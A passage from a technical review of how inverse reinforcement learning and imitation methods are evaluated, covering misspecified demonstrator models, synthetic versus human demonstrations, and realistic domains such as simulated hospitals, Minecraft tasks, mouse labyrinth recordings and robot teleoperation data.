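When people provide the demonstrations, even the reward they were pursuing is partly a guess. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, describe a simulated task where a five-fingered hand opens a door. The built-in reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the people who controlled the hand decided for themselves when they had finished, and they may have stopped a little early. Orsini and colleagues still consider the built-in reward a reasonable way to score policies.

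### The circularity problem

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, follows Boltzmann choice, or maximises causal entropy. These are also the easiest demonstrators to program. If the designer generates demonstrations from the same model that the algorithm assumes, the test mostly measures optimisation, meaning how well the algorithm can invert that model. It provides no evidence about how the algorithm handles demonstrators that behave differently.

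Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with a snack (reward 4) one step to the left and a meal (reward 10) three steps to the right. It chooses once and can't turn back. The learner is given the snack's reward and has to infer the meal's reward, $r$. It models the agent's choice as Boltzmann with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so in its model the agent compares 4 with $0.9^2 r = 0.81r$.

If the demonstrator works this way, it compares 4 with 8.1 and takes the snack with probability $1/(1+e^{4.1}) \approx 0.016$. Given enough demonstrations, the learner solves $4 - 0.81r = -4.1$ and gets the correct value, $r = 10$.

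If the demonstrator is short-sighted, with $\gamma = 0.5$, but otherwise the same, it compares 4 with $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$ and takes the snack with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$. The learner, which still assumes $\gamma = 0.9$, solves $4 - 0.81r = 1.5$ and gets $r \approx 3.09$, so it assigns the meal a lower reward than the snack. An agent that optimises this reward takes the snack even when both are one step away, and gets 4 when it could have had 10.

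More demonstrations at this fork would not help, because a patient agent with a meal reward of 3.09 also takes the snack 82% of the time. The learner's predictions match the recordings perfectly.

A second fork with both prizes one step away would reveal that the learner's model is wrong. There the short-sighted agent takes the meal 99.8% of the time, which implies $r = 10$. A learner that weights the two forks equally settles on $r \approx 5.0$ and fits neither. It predicts the snack 49% of the time at the first fork, against 82% in the recordings, and the meal 73% of the time at the second, against 99.8%. Varying the demonstration environment can therefore reveal that a model is wrong, although the mismatch alone doesn't identify which part.

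No algorithm can infer a demonstrator's reward from behaviour without some assumption about the demonstrator. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) restates a short proof by Armstrong and Mindermann. Any reward explains the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy. Even if the planner has to respond to the reward, the reward is still ambiguous, because an agent that maximises $r$ behaves just like one that minimises $-r$.

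Matched tests are still useful because if an algorithm fails when all its assumptions hold, the cause must be the code, the optimiser, too little data or the ambiguity of the reward, and those problems are worth finding first. But demonstrations from an exact planner that always acts optimally are not a matched test for a Boltzmann learner. The planner always takes the meal at the fork, and every increase in $r$ makes that behaviour more probable under the learner's model. No finite reward fits best, so the learner's output depends on its penalty for large rewards or on when training stops.

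### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate work out when a wrong model of the demonstrator is harmless. Let $f$ be the function from rewards to policies that the learner assumes the demonstrator uses, and let $g$ be the function the demonstrator really uses. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R)$, where $R$ is the true reward. The model is robust if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R$. Skalse and Abate consider two definitions of equivalence: the rewards have the same optimal policies, or they rank all policies in the same order.

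The learner must also recover an equivalent reward when its model is right, and the demonstrator must never produce a policy that the model rules out.

Under these conditions, they prove that $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that turns every reward into an equivalent one. The real demonstrator must therefore behave as the assumed one would with an equivalent reward. An agent with $\beta = 2$ passes this test for a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$, since doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the reward. The short-sighted agent at the fork fails because it acts like a patient agent that prefers a different outcome.

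If the only aim is to get the optimal policy right, the demonstrator can depart a long way from the Boltzmann model. The model assigns the highest $Q$ to whichever action the demonstrator takes most often in a state, so the learned reward has the right optimal policy whenever the most frequent action in each state is the best one.

This tolerance holds only in the world where the demonstrations took place. A mildly short-sighted agent with $\gamma = 0.7$ values the snack at 4 and the meal at 4.9 at the fork, so it usually takes the meal, which is the right choice. The learner infers $r \approx 6.05$, which is too low but still leads to the meal. If the meal is three steps further away, it is still the better option, since $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$. But it is worth only about 3.6 under the learned reward, so an agent trained on that reward takes the snack.

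*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward, focusing on wrong parameters and errors in the observed policy. At the fork, the effect of a wrong discount factor grows with the distance to the meal. If the demonstrator has $\gamma = 0.85$ and the learner assumes 0.9, the learner infers 8.9 for a meal three steps away and 3.2 for a meal 21 steps away. An error that hardly matters in a small gridworld could therefore ruin the result in a task with long delays.

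### Demonstrators with planted errors

A designer can break the circle by building a demonstrator with a known reward and a known flaw. Shah and colleagues did this in gridworlds with several rewarding and harmful locations, where a move sometimes slips sideways. They simulated five flawed planners:

- The myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead and never notices distant rewards.
- The naive hyperbolic agent discounts the near future steeply and doesn't expect to be tempted. It sets off for a large reward and stops at a small one on the way.
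- The sophisticated hyperbolic agent has the same impatience but foresees it, and takes a longer and more dangerous route around the small reward.
- The overconfident agent overestimates the chance that its moves will succeed, so it walks close to danger.
- The underconfident agent makes the opposite mistake and takes long detours.

The sophisticated agent is especially hard for an ordinary IRL method because it goes out of its way to avoid something it likes. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice could easily infer that the agent dislikes it.

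Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's flaw from data. They trained a neural network, built to imitate the steps of a planning algorithm, to reproduce how the demonstrator turned rewards into behaviour. They then searched for the reward that best explained new behaviour. To get around the impossibility proof, they either gave the learner some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

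Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that only approximates planning. As a result, exact planning with a slightly wrong model did better than approximate planning with a flexible one. The networks tested were those available in 2019, so the balance may have shifted since. Planted errors made it possible to separate the two effects, which nobody could have done with human data.

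A demonstrator's errors can make its reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whatever the size of the two rewards nearby, so its behaviour carries no information about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which one is larger. A benchmark whose demonstrators are all optimal may therefore be harder in this respect than one with flawed demonstrators.

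The best-known benchmark with planted errors concerns preference comparisons. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a program that stands in for a human teacher. It sees two short clips of behaviour, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and uses the true reward to decide which is better. With $G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$ for a clip of $H$ steps, it prefers $\sigma^1$ with probability

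$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\beta\,[\,G(\sigma^0) - G(\sigma^1)\,]\right)}.$$

The discount here runs backwards, so a low $\gamma$ makes the teacher forget the start of the clip. Changing one setting at a time gives six teachers:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | chooses at random according to the formula, with $\beta = 1$ |
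| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | calls it a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so recent steps count most |

These errors differ in kind. Stoc sometimes gets close calls wrong but picks the better clip 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 points. Mistake gets one answer in ten wrong, however obvious the question. Myopic puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

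Lee and colleagues tested two preference learners on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both learners did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose answers are never wrong, and often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On the four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, possibly because a teacher that has to choose between two nearly identical clips passes on a distinction that hardly matters.

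The poor results with Stoc complicate the circularity argument. Both learners assume exactly the formula that Stoc uses, with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so this was a matched test. A correct model of the demonstrator's noise doesn't remove the noise, so a matched test can still be a demanding test of how well a method uses limited data.

Later work has reused these teachers, such as *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for noisy preferences and uses Oracle, Equal and Mistake. Reuse makes results comparable, but a method that copes with random flips may still fail when errors are systematic, as Myopic's are. None of the six teachers has been shown to resemble a particular group of people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single flaw may not model real behaviour well, and leave it to users to combine flaws.

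### Trained agents against people

The largest comparison of synthetic and human demonstrations for adversarial imitation is by Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices in the GAIL and AIRL family of methods. Eight of their ten tasks, five with standard Gym robots and three with the simulated hand, used demonstrations from trained agents. The other two repeated the hand tasks of opening a door and hammering a nail with human demonstrations. Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the learner was trained on every twentieth step of them.

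Orsini and colleagues conclude that "artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human data", because the best design for adversarial imitation learning depended on who produced the demonstrations. AIRL's reward did best when the demonstrators were trained agents, but GAIL's did better when they were people. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with agent demonstrations and hurt with human ones. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and stronger protection against overfitting also worked better with human demonstrations.

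They suggest that the best reward changes because GAIL's penalties are less severe when the learner can't match a human's behaviour exactly. With a perfect discriminator, the penalty for entering a state that the demonstrator never enters is bounded under GAIL's reward but unbounded under AIRL's.

The learner could not match the human demonstrations in this case, partly because of how they were recorded. People ended their demonstrations when they liked, and some took more than 200 steps, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200. Some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed. The comparison therefore changed both the demonstrator and the recording procedure, and Orsini and colleagues warn against general conclusions from two tasks. Their results are good evidence that a ranking from synthetic data can change with human data, but weaker evidence that human behaviour itself is the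 cause.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found a similar reversal with different methods. They collected demonstrations for simulated robot arms from three sources: saved versions of an agent at various stages of training, one experienced person, and six people of mixed skill. The table shows success rates in per cent for putting a can in a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a peg (Square). BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from recordings that include rewards and doesn't act in the environment during training.

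| Task and demonstrator | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, trained agent | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 |
| Can, one experienced person | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 |
| Can, six people | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 |
| Square, one experienced person | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Square, six people | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 |

BCQ scores highest on demonstrations from the trained agent and lowest on those from people. One possible explanation is that the agent's recordings mix good and bad attempts, which an algorithm that uses rewards can tell apart. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this by having one person record a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. BCQ should have been able to distinguish the successes from the failures, but it succeeded only 44.7% of the time, compared with 70.0% for cloning with memory.

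Memory makes less difference with the trained agent's data than with the data from six people (4 points against 14 on Can), probably because trained agents usually choose each action from the current state alone, while people also remember what they just tried. A benchmark with only such agents as demonstrators would undervalue methods with memory.

Mixed skill also affects the methods differently. On Square, cloning scored 58.7% with 100 demonstrations from the two best operators. Adding 100 from the two worst lowered that to 46.7%, but the same 100 raised cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, still evaluates its method on the recordings from six people.

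More recently, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) found in *SynthDemo-RL* that synthetic demonstrations can be much worse to learn from than human ones. They wrote a controller that reads the exact positions of objects from the simulator and moves a robot arm through a list of waypoints, which a language model revises after failures. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on three LIBERO suites with 50 successful demonstrations per task, either from the controller or from people, and kept everything else the same. The model succeeded 56.7% of the time when trained on the controller's demonstrations and 97.7% of the time when trained on human ones.

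The controller moved abruptly, with commands at their limits in 15.8% of frames, compared with 2.7% for people. Kingetsu and colleagues slowed it to human speeds and re-recorded all its demonstrations on one suite. This removed the abruptness, but the learner's success rate rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%, far below the 97.8% with human data. The shape of the paths and the choice of grasps may account for some of the rest. All the controller's demonstrations had passed the simulator's success check, so a demonstrator's success does not guarantee that a learner can imitate it.

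Further training with the success check as the reward raised the first model to 96.0%. When a learner can train on the true reward, the source of the demonstrations matters much less. In a test of imitation, which omits this training, the source can matter more than the algorithm. Kingetsu and colleagues used only one model, so their study does not test whether the ranking of methods changes.

### Why designers still use synthetic demonstrators

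Lee and colleagues point out that nobody has access to a person's reward function. This is the usual argument for known rewards, and it is also the strongest one for synthetic demonstrators. Simulation also saves people work, which matters most when the learner keeps asking questions. On the robot-arm tasks in B-Pref, a run could use up to 20,000 comparisons, so ten runs with one teacher need up to 200,000 answers. People have to record demonstrations only once, and Orsini and colleagues trained their huge number of agents on existing recordings. The work of producing human data is therefore a good reason to simulate preference teachers and a weaker one to simulate demonstrators.

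Synthetic demonstrators also give the designer more control, because the designer can put them into a new environment whenever a test requires it. This is essential for identifying a reward from behaviour in several worlds. Kingetsu and colleagues used their controller to produce demonstrations for 57 changed tasks from LIBERO-PRO that had no human demonstrations. π0.5 had never succeeded on 27 of them, but after fine-tuning on the synthetic demonstrations it succeeded at least occasionally on every one.

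But trained agents can demonstrate only tasks that reinforcement learning can solve. Mandlekar and colleagues had human demonstrations for all five of their simulated tasks but agent data for only two, because their reinforcement learning algorithm failed on the other three even after a lot of tuning.

A benchmark for recovering rewards probably still has to use synthetic demonstrators. It can avoid the worst of the circularity by generating each set of demonstrations twice, once from the model the algorithm assumes and once from a planner with a different flaw, and publishing both scores. At the fork, it would report both 3.09 and 10.

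## What is gained and lost as the domain becomes more realistic?

A designer can generate demonstrations from two different planners only in a domain where planners work. This is easy in a simulation where a path forks towards a snack and a meal, but impossible with a real mouse, because the designer can't choose how it plans. Most domains lie between these two, and the more realistic ones tend to give the designer less control over the demonstrator and less certainty about the reward or behaviour mode used for scoring.

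### From grids to recordings

Small gridworlds are the simplest domains. Objectworld, which Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced in 2011, is a larger grid with randomly placed coloured objects, where a cell's reward depends on its distance from objects of particular colours. Locomotion simulators such as Ant and Hopper have continuous movement and physics. Driving simulators add other vehicles, and robot manipulation adds camera images and contact between objects. The most realistic domains are recordings of real animals, people or patients, for which nobody has written a reward.

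| Domain | Exact optimal policy? | Reward known? | Cost of a run and affordable repeats | What else can cause a failure | Closeness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gridworld | yes | yes | seconds to minutes; dozens | very little | remote |
| Objectworld | yes | yes | minutes; dozens | features that can't express the reward | remote, but it can test new layouts |
| Locomotion simulator | no, trained agents approximate it | yes | hours; about 5 to 15 | failed policy training, episode endings | fair for movement, poor for goals |
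| Driving simulator | rarely | yes, if programs do the driving | hours; about 5 to 10 | the behaviour of the other cars | moderate |
| Robot manipulation simulator | no | the success check is, the operator's preferences are not | hours to days; often 1 to 5 | camera view, grasping, recording style | close |
| Recorded behaviour | no | no | minutes to hours for a fit; new data are expensive | wrong model of the demonstrator, preprocessing, number of goals | this is the use |

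The compute needed can only be estimated roughly, since it depends on the method and the hardware. Each method needs repeated runs because two runs of the same method can differ a lot. Suppose that normalised scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that one method is better than another by 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 63 runs of each method. That may take an afternoon on a gridworld, but few groups would have enough compute to do it with a large robot model. With five runs of each method, the smallest difference the researcher could detect as reliably is about 0.18.

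The last row breaks the pattern because a researcher can fit a model to recordings in minutes, without anything having to act in the world. But refitting with a new random seed doesn't add animals, so the number of demonstrators limits the evidence however many seeds the researcher runs.

Realism also has two separate parts, the complexity of the world and the complexity of the objective. Ant has much harder physics than Objectworld, but its objective is mostly to run forward, while an Objectworld reward can depend on several colours and distances at once. Moving from Objectworld to Ant therefore makes reward inference easier, even though the world is more realistic.

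### Real dynamics with a planted policy

One compromise is to learn the world from real data and plant the decision-maker in it. Chan, Bica and colleagues (2021), in *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment*, did this for hospital care. Medkit, as they call it, splits the probability of a patient's record into two factors:

$$p(\vec x, \vec y) = \underbrace{P(x_1)\prod_{t \ge 2} P(x_t \mid \vec x_{t-1}, \vec y_{t-1})}_{\text{patient}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{t \ge 1} Q(y_t \mid \vec x_t, \vec y_{t-1})}_{\text{clinician}}$$

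Here $x_t$ is the patient's condition at time $t$, $y_t$ is the treatment, and an arrow denotes all values up to that time. Chan and colleagues fit the patient factor to records from general wards or intensive care units. The user can then replace the clinician factor with any policy.

The built-in policies have adjustable flaws. A simulated clinician can ignore some of the measurements, look back over more or less of the patient's history, or choose more or less consistently (the $\beta$ of the softmax model). The user can also mix several policies to imitate a team. To test an IRL method, the user takes demonstrations from a policy trained on a reward they chose.

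To check realism, Chan and colleagues trained a network on synthetic ward records and tested its predictions on real ones. For three of their four patient models, the predictive score was 0.95 or 0.96 with two possible treatments and 0.88 to 0.91 with four or eight. The simplest model scored between 0.56 and 0.67.

Chan and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. They describe its score as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means random guessing, but they list values from 0.17 to 0.42. The simplest patient model has the highest values, so these are probably distances from 0.5, a common way to report such scores. If so, the classifier scored about 0.67 to 0.92 and could still distinguish the records. Chan and colleagues regard the synthetic records as representative, which seems a bit generous on this measure.

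A harder problem is that the patient models are trained only on treatments that real clinicians gave. In hospital data, sicker patients get more treatment, so a naive model can learn that treatment makes people worse. One of the patient models uses a method designed to remove this bias. Even so, a planted policy that treats patients in unusual ways leads to situations for which the model has little training data. Chan and colleagues concede that Medkit is limited by how well its models predict outcomes, but they consider this less serious when the aim is to infer the policy.

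In a simulated hospital, the planted policy produced the synthetic records, so scoring a method against that policy is valid even if the simulated patients respond wrongly to a drug. Scoring against a planted reward is also valid, as long as the evaluation takes place in the simulated hospital. But wrong drug responses weaken the claim that a method that does well in the simulation would do well on a real ward.

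Medkit's most useful result for benchmark design is that the ranking of imitation methods can change with how consistently the simulated clinician chooses. Chan and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with three more elaborate methods while varying this consistency. The gaps were small at first, with cloning slightly behind, but cloning was the best on average when the clinician was most erratic. A fixed set of hospital records has only one level of consistency, so a comparison on it could have produced either ranking.

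They also argue that Medkit gives steadier comparisons than standard control tasks. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the returns of cloning and a Bayesian IRL method varied too much to show which was better, while prediction accuracy on held-out Medkit records separated them clearly. But the two tests use different scores as well as different domains. Accuracy at predicting single actions is usually less noisy than the return from a whole episode, and it doesn't measure the accumulating errors that make cloning fail in use.

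### No reward function at all

By contrast, MineRL BASALT, a competition set in the video game Minecraft, gives up the reward function to include tasks for which the designers expected one to be hard to write. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) proposed four tasks, each with a short English description and a set of human demonstrations. People who have read the description judge the agents. A program can easily count how many diamonds a player has collected, but it can't easily decide whether a pile of blocks is a house.

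*BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset of demonstrations and evaluations for BASALT, points out that human feedback isn't critical for identifying the task in most standard benchmarks. On Hopper, as the constant-reward agent showed, staying upright is enough for a decent score. In BASALT, an agent can learn what to do only from the human data.

When a realistic domain has no known reward, researchers can't compute a return, an EVD or a distance between rewards, so people have to judge the agents. This takes time, especially when the agents differ only slightly. If judges preferred one agent to another 55% of the time, a researcher would need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that the preference wasn't due to chance. In a grid with a known reward, a researcher could measure a difference like that in seconds. Human judgement is also hard to repeat exactly, since next year's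 judges may have a different idea of what a good house looks like.

Training with people in the loop also makes failures harder to trace. According to the *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a team's training code could ask people for feedback if those people needed no more than 30 minutes of training. This is close to how a company might teach a real system, but when the learner fails, it may have learned the wrong thing from good feedback, or the feedback may have been poor.

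BASALT can show that people are satisfied with what an agent did, but not that the agent has the right objective, because it could satisfy them for the wrong reason.

### Ten thirsty mice

Recorded animal behaviour has neither a reward function nor a task description. The best-studied example for IRL comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, who let ten thirsty mice move freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth branches like a binary tree and has 127 nodes (63 junctions and 64 dead ends). One dead end had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The entrance led back to the home cage.

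Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. Their method, SWIRL, assumes that the mouse is in one of a few behaviour modes at each step, each mode with its own reward. The chance of switching depends on the current mode and the mouse's location. In the main version, S-2, the reward also depends on the previous location. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used the same trajectories for PRISM, in which a small neural network with memory estimates the active mode at each step.

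Nobody can compare the recovered rewards with the true ones, so both groups score their models by held-out log-likelihood. They fit the model to some of the trajectories and measure how probable it makes the actions in the rest:

$$\text{LL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \sum_{z} p(z_t = z \mid \text{steps before } t,\ s_t)\; \pi_z(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The inner sum is the probability of the recorded action, averaged over the modes $z$ that the mouse might be in. A score of 0 would mean the model gave every recorded action a probability of 1. A model that gave each of the labyrinth's four actions the same probability would score $\log \tfrac14 = -1.39$.

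Sheng and colleagues report log-likelihoods per step of −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. These correspond to a typical probability for a recorded action of 0.52 under PRISM and 0.48 under SWIRL, against 0.42 for a version of PRISM with a single mode. The difference of 0.08 per step between PRISM and SWIRL adds up to 40 over a trajectory of 500 steps. If the scores are comparable, PRISM therefore makes a typical trajectory $e^{40}$ times as probable as SWIRL does.

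The SWIRL and PRISM scores may not be comparable. SWIRL's score follows the formula above, in which an action is never used to predict itself. PRISM's network receives the current location and action before it estimates the mode, and Sheng and colleagues don't state whether they removed the action when they computed the test score.

Letting a model see the action before it infers the mode could raise its score a lot. Suppose a mouse at a junction is equally likely to be in two modes, one of which goes left 90% of the time and the other right 90% of the time. A model that predicts the action in advance gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. A model that is given the action first can pick the mode that fits, and it scores $\log 0.9 = -0.11$. The values it assigns to left and right add up to 1.8, so they aren't valid probabilities.

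Such a model could score a perfect 0 without inferring anything if it had four modes that each always chose a different action. PRISM scores −0.59 with four modes, so it isn't doing this on any large scale. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues also discourage it by penalising rapid changes of mode. But a milder form of the same effect could easily produce an advantage of 0.08.

The evaluation of both methods has another weakness. Each mouse contributed about 24 trajectories on average. Ke and colleagues trained on 80% of the trajectories and tested on the rest. Unless they held out whole mice, nearly every test trajectory came from a mouse in the training data, so the score measures how well the model predicts these ten mice, not mice in general.

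### How many goals does a mouse have?

Researchers often use held-out log-likelihood to choose the number of modes. Sheng and colleagues report the following scores for the labyrinth and for a set of robot recordings discussed below.

| Modes | Labyrinth | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
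| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The values in both columns are still rising at six modes. Sheng and colleagues chose three modes for the labyrinth because they see a plateau starting at four, the task has two obvious goals (water and home) plus exploration, and Ke and colleagues had used three. Ke and colleagues found that a fourth mode mainly split exploration into two similar modes.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, fitted another switching method, HIQL, to recordings from the same experiment and chose two modes, "thirsty" and "tired". They used the Bayesian information criterion, $k \ln n - 2 \ln L$, which penalises each of a model's $k$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of data points and $L$ is the model's likelihood. Their trajectories were also much shorter. So the number of goals inferred from the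 recordings also depends on the criterion and the preprocessing.

The scores do support the weaker claim that several rewards for each location and action predict the mice's behaviour better than one fixed reward. This doesn't prove that the mice switched goals, because a mouse that had a single goal but avoided corridors it had just searched would also behave differently on each visit to the same junction. A model without memory could fit that behaviour only by adding modes. Ke and colleagues found that letting the reward depend on three or four locations raised the likelihood further but left the inferred modes almost unchanged.

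A higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a more accurate reward either. On its own synthetic grid, PRISM had the highest held-out likelihood, but a single-mode method had a smaller error on one of the two true rewards (2.06 against PRISM's 2.40). Sheng and colleagues say PRISM has the lowest error on both, which contradicts their own numbers.

### Visits to water and home

The likelihood can't show that a mode represents "looking for water", so both groups also compare the inferred modes with events in the recordings. In Ke and colleagues' example trajectory, visits to the water port come near the end of a water segment, and visits to the entrance usually come at the end of a home segment. Simpler versions of SWIRL produced water segments without a visit to the port. The method had no information about where the port or the home cage was, so the match is decent evidence that the modes aren't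 arbitrary.

But the visits come from the same trajectories that the model was fitted to, so any method that looks for places where a mouse often ends up is likely to find the port and the entrance. The criterion is also somewhat flexible. Ke and colleagues accept home segments that never reach the entrance, on the grounds that they may end at a node next to it. Exploration has no matching event, so no visit could show that an "explore" label is wrong.

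Ke and colleagues also point to the reward that S-2 inferred for the port. In exploration mode, a mouse gets 0.7 for reaching the port, 1.0 for leaving it and only 0.4 for staying. This fits the 90-second rule, which the model wasn't given. However, the port is a dead end, and a mouse has to leave every dead end eventually. Comparing the port with the other 63 dead ends would show whether the pattern is related to water.

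The most convincing check uses a second group of mice that were not thirsty. When Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to this group, the "thirsty" mode disappeared, and the two modes they found were "exploring" and "tired". Because the experimenters controlled whether the mice were thirsty, this is the closest the labyrinth data come to a known answer. A method that found a water goal in every trajectory would have failed the check. However, the check applies only to the group as a whole, and can't show whether a particular thirsty mouse was looking for water at a particular moment.

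Brain recordings are another source of independent evidence. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena while researchers measured dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses to signal reward, among other things. The correlations between the five inferred rewards and the average dopamine level were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. The strongest accounts for less than a quarter of the variation. These results give some support for the first and fourth modes and practically none for the second.

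Without an independent check, researchers can start to treat inferred rewards as the truth. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, split the labyrinth data into water, home and exploration segments with an existing algorithm and inferred a reward for each. They acknowledge that the true rewards are unknown, but use the inferred ones as "effective ground truth" to evaluate a new method. A match shows only that the two methods give similar results, and both could be wrong in the same way.

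They also drew an idealised map, with reward only at the port for the water goal, only at the home cage for the home goal, and a small uniform reward for exploration. Both the reference and the new method's rewards had a correlation of about 0.4 with this map, whereas the new method had reached 0.96 on a simulated grid with known rewards. The 0.4 is hard to interpret. The methods may be wrong, the mice may want things the map leaves out, or the rewards may differ from the map only by harmless shaping, which can also lower a correlation.

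Labyrinth studies disagree about whether animals switch between goals or blend them. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their method's better likelihood that goals change in steps, while Wang and colleagues favour continuous mixtures, mainly on the basis of other behaviour such as grooming and turning. A synthetic domain could test whether each method reports steps when the true goals are blended, or a blend when they change in steps.

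### Four phases in robot recordings

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. PRISM requires finite sets of states and actions, so they converted each camera image to a vector with a pretrained network, grouped the images into 2,048 clusters, and grouped the arm's movements into 32. With four modes, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry, and idle.

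The phases occur in a sensible order, and their boundaries look consistent across objects and rooms. This shows that the recordings have regular parts and that PRISM can find them without labels, but not that the operators changed goals. A person whose only goal is to put a carrot on a plate still has to approach the carrot, grasp it and carry it. One reward for a carrot on the plate could explain all three phases if the state includes where the carrot is and whether the gripper holds it.

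Sheng and colleagues also chose the number of modes. The likelihood kept rising up to six modes, as the table above shows, but they stopped at four because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret, and the new modes picked up brief adjustments of the gripper. This is reasonable for a readable summary, but a person's goals may not be so easy to interpret.

How images are converted to clusters also affects the result. An average recording passes through only seven or eight of the 2,048 clusters. With a different pretrained network, SigLIP2, visually distinct images fell into the same cluster more often, and the likelihood was consistently lower. A phase boundary may therefore mark a change in how the images were grouped rather than in what the operator was doing.

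Two further tests would make the phases more informative. People could mark where they think each phase begins without seeing PRISM's output, and the researchers could measure the agreement. The researchers could also train a policy on the "grasp" reward alone and check whether the robot grasps an object it hasn't seen. That would help check Sheng and colleagues' suggestion that the recovered rewards reveal which objective an agent was pursuing.

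### Do results in simple domains carry over?

Simple domains would be useful despite being unrealistic if the method that does best there also does best in harder ones. The evidence from work on switching rewards is mixed. On a five-by-five grid, HIQL predicted behaviour better than an older method with smoothly changing rewards, and it did so again for both groups of labyrinth mice. SWIRL's S-2 beat its simpler versions on a synthetic grid and in the labyrinth. In the empty arena, however, S-2 did worse than S-1, the version whose reward ignores the previous location.

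The arena result probably reflects differences between the arena and the grid. Ke and colleagues made water available only once per visit in the grid, as in the labyrinth, so the previous location matters. The arena had no water port, and its states were types of movement, such as sniffing or running, with repeats merged. They suspect that merging made the time between steps too irregular for history to help. The grid predicted the winning method in the labyrinth, which it was modelled on, but not in the arena.

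The same caution applies to robustness. Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL still worked reasonably well when they scrambled 30% of the states and actions in their synthetic data, and they take this as a sign that it suits real animal data. But scrambling produces random errors, and real animals are more likely to depart from the model in systematic ways, such as a habit of turning left.

Sheng and colleagues say that three network types inside PRISM ranked the same for mice and robots, which is roughly true. The transformer, a type of network that processes a whole sequence at once, came last in both domains, and in the labyrinth it scored no better with three modes than PRISM did with one. The other two swapped places but were close together in both domains.

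The ranking of methods can also change with the demonstrator, as it did in Medkit and in Mandlekar and colleagues' robot tests. Results from a simple domain are therefore a poor guide to a harder one if the simple domain's demonstrators are much more consistent than the real ones.

When researchers use simulation to choose a policy for a real robot, ranking the policies correctly matters more than predicting their exact success rates. Suppose that three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation and 30%, 20% and 10% on the robot. The simulator greatly overestimates all three success rates, but the policy that scores best in simulation is also the best on the robot. If the robot results are instead 40%, 60% and 20%, the simulator's estimates are closer on average, but the policy that scores best in simulation has a success rate on the robot 20 points below the best.

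Testing whether a simulator ranks policies correctly takes more than a few policies. With three, a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The policies should also be close in quality, because almost any simulator will rank a good policy above a broken one.

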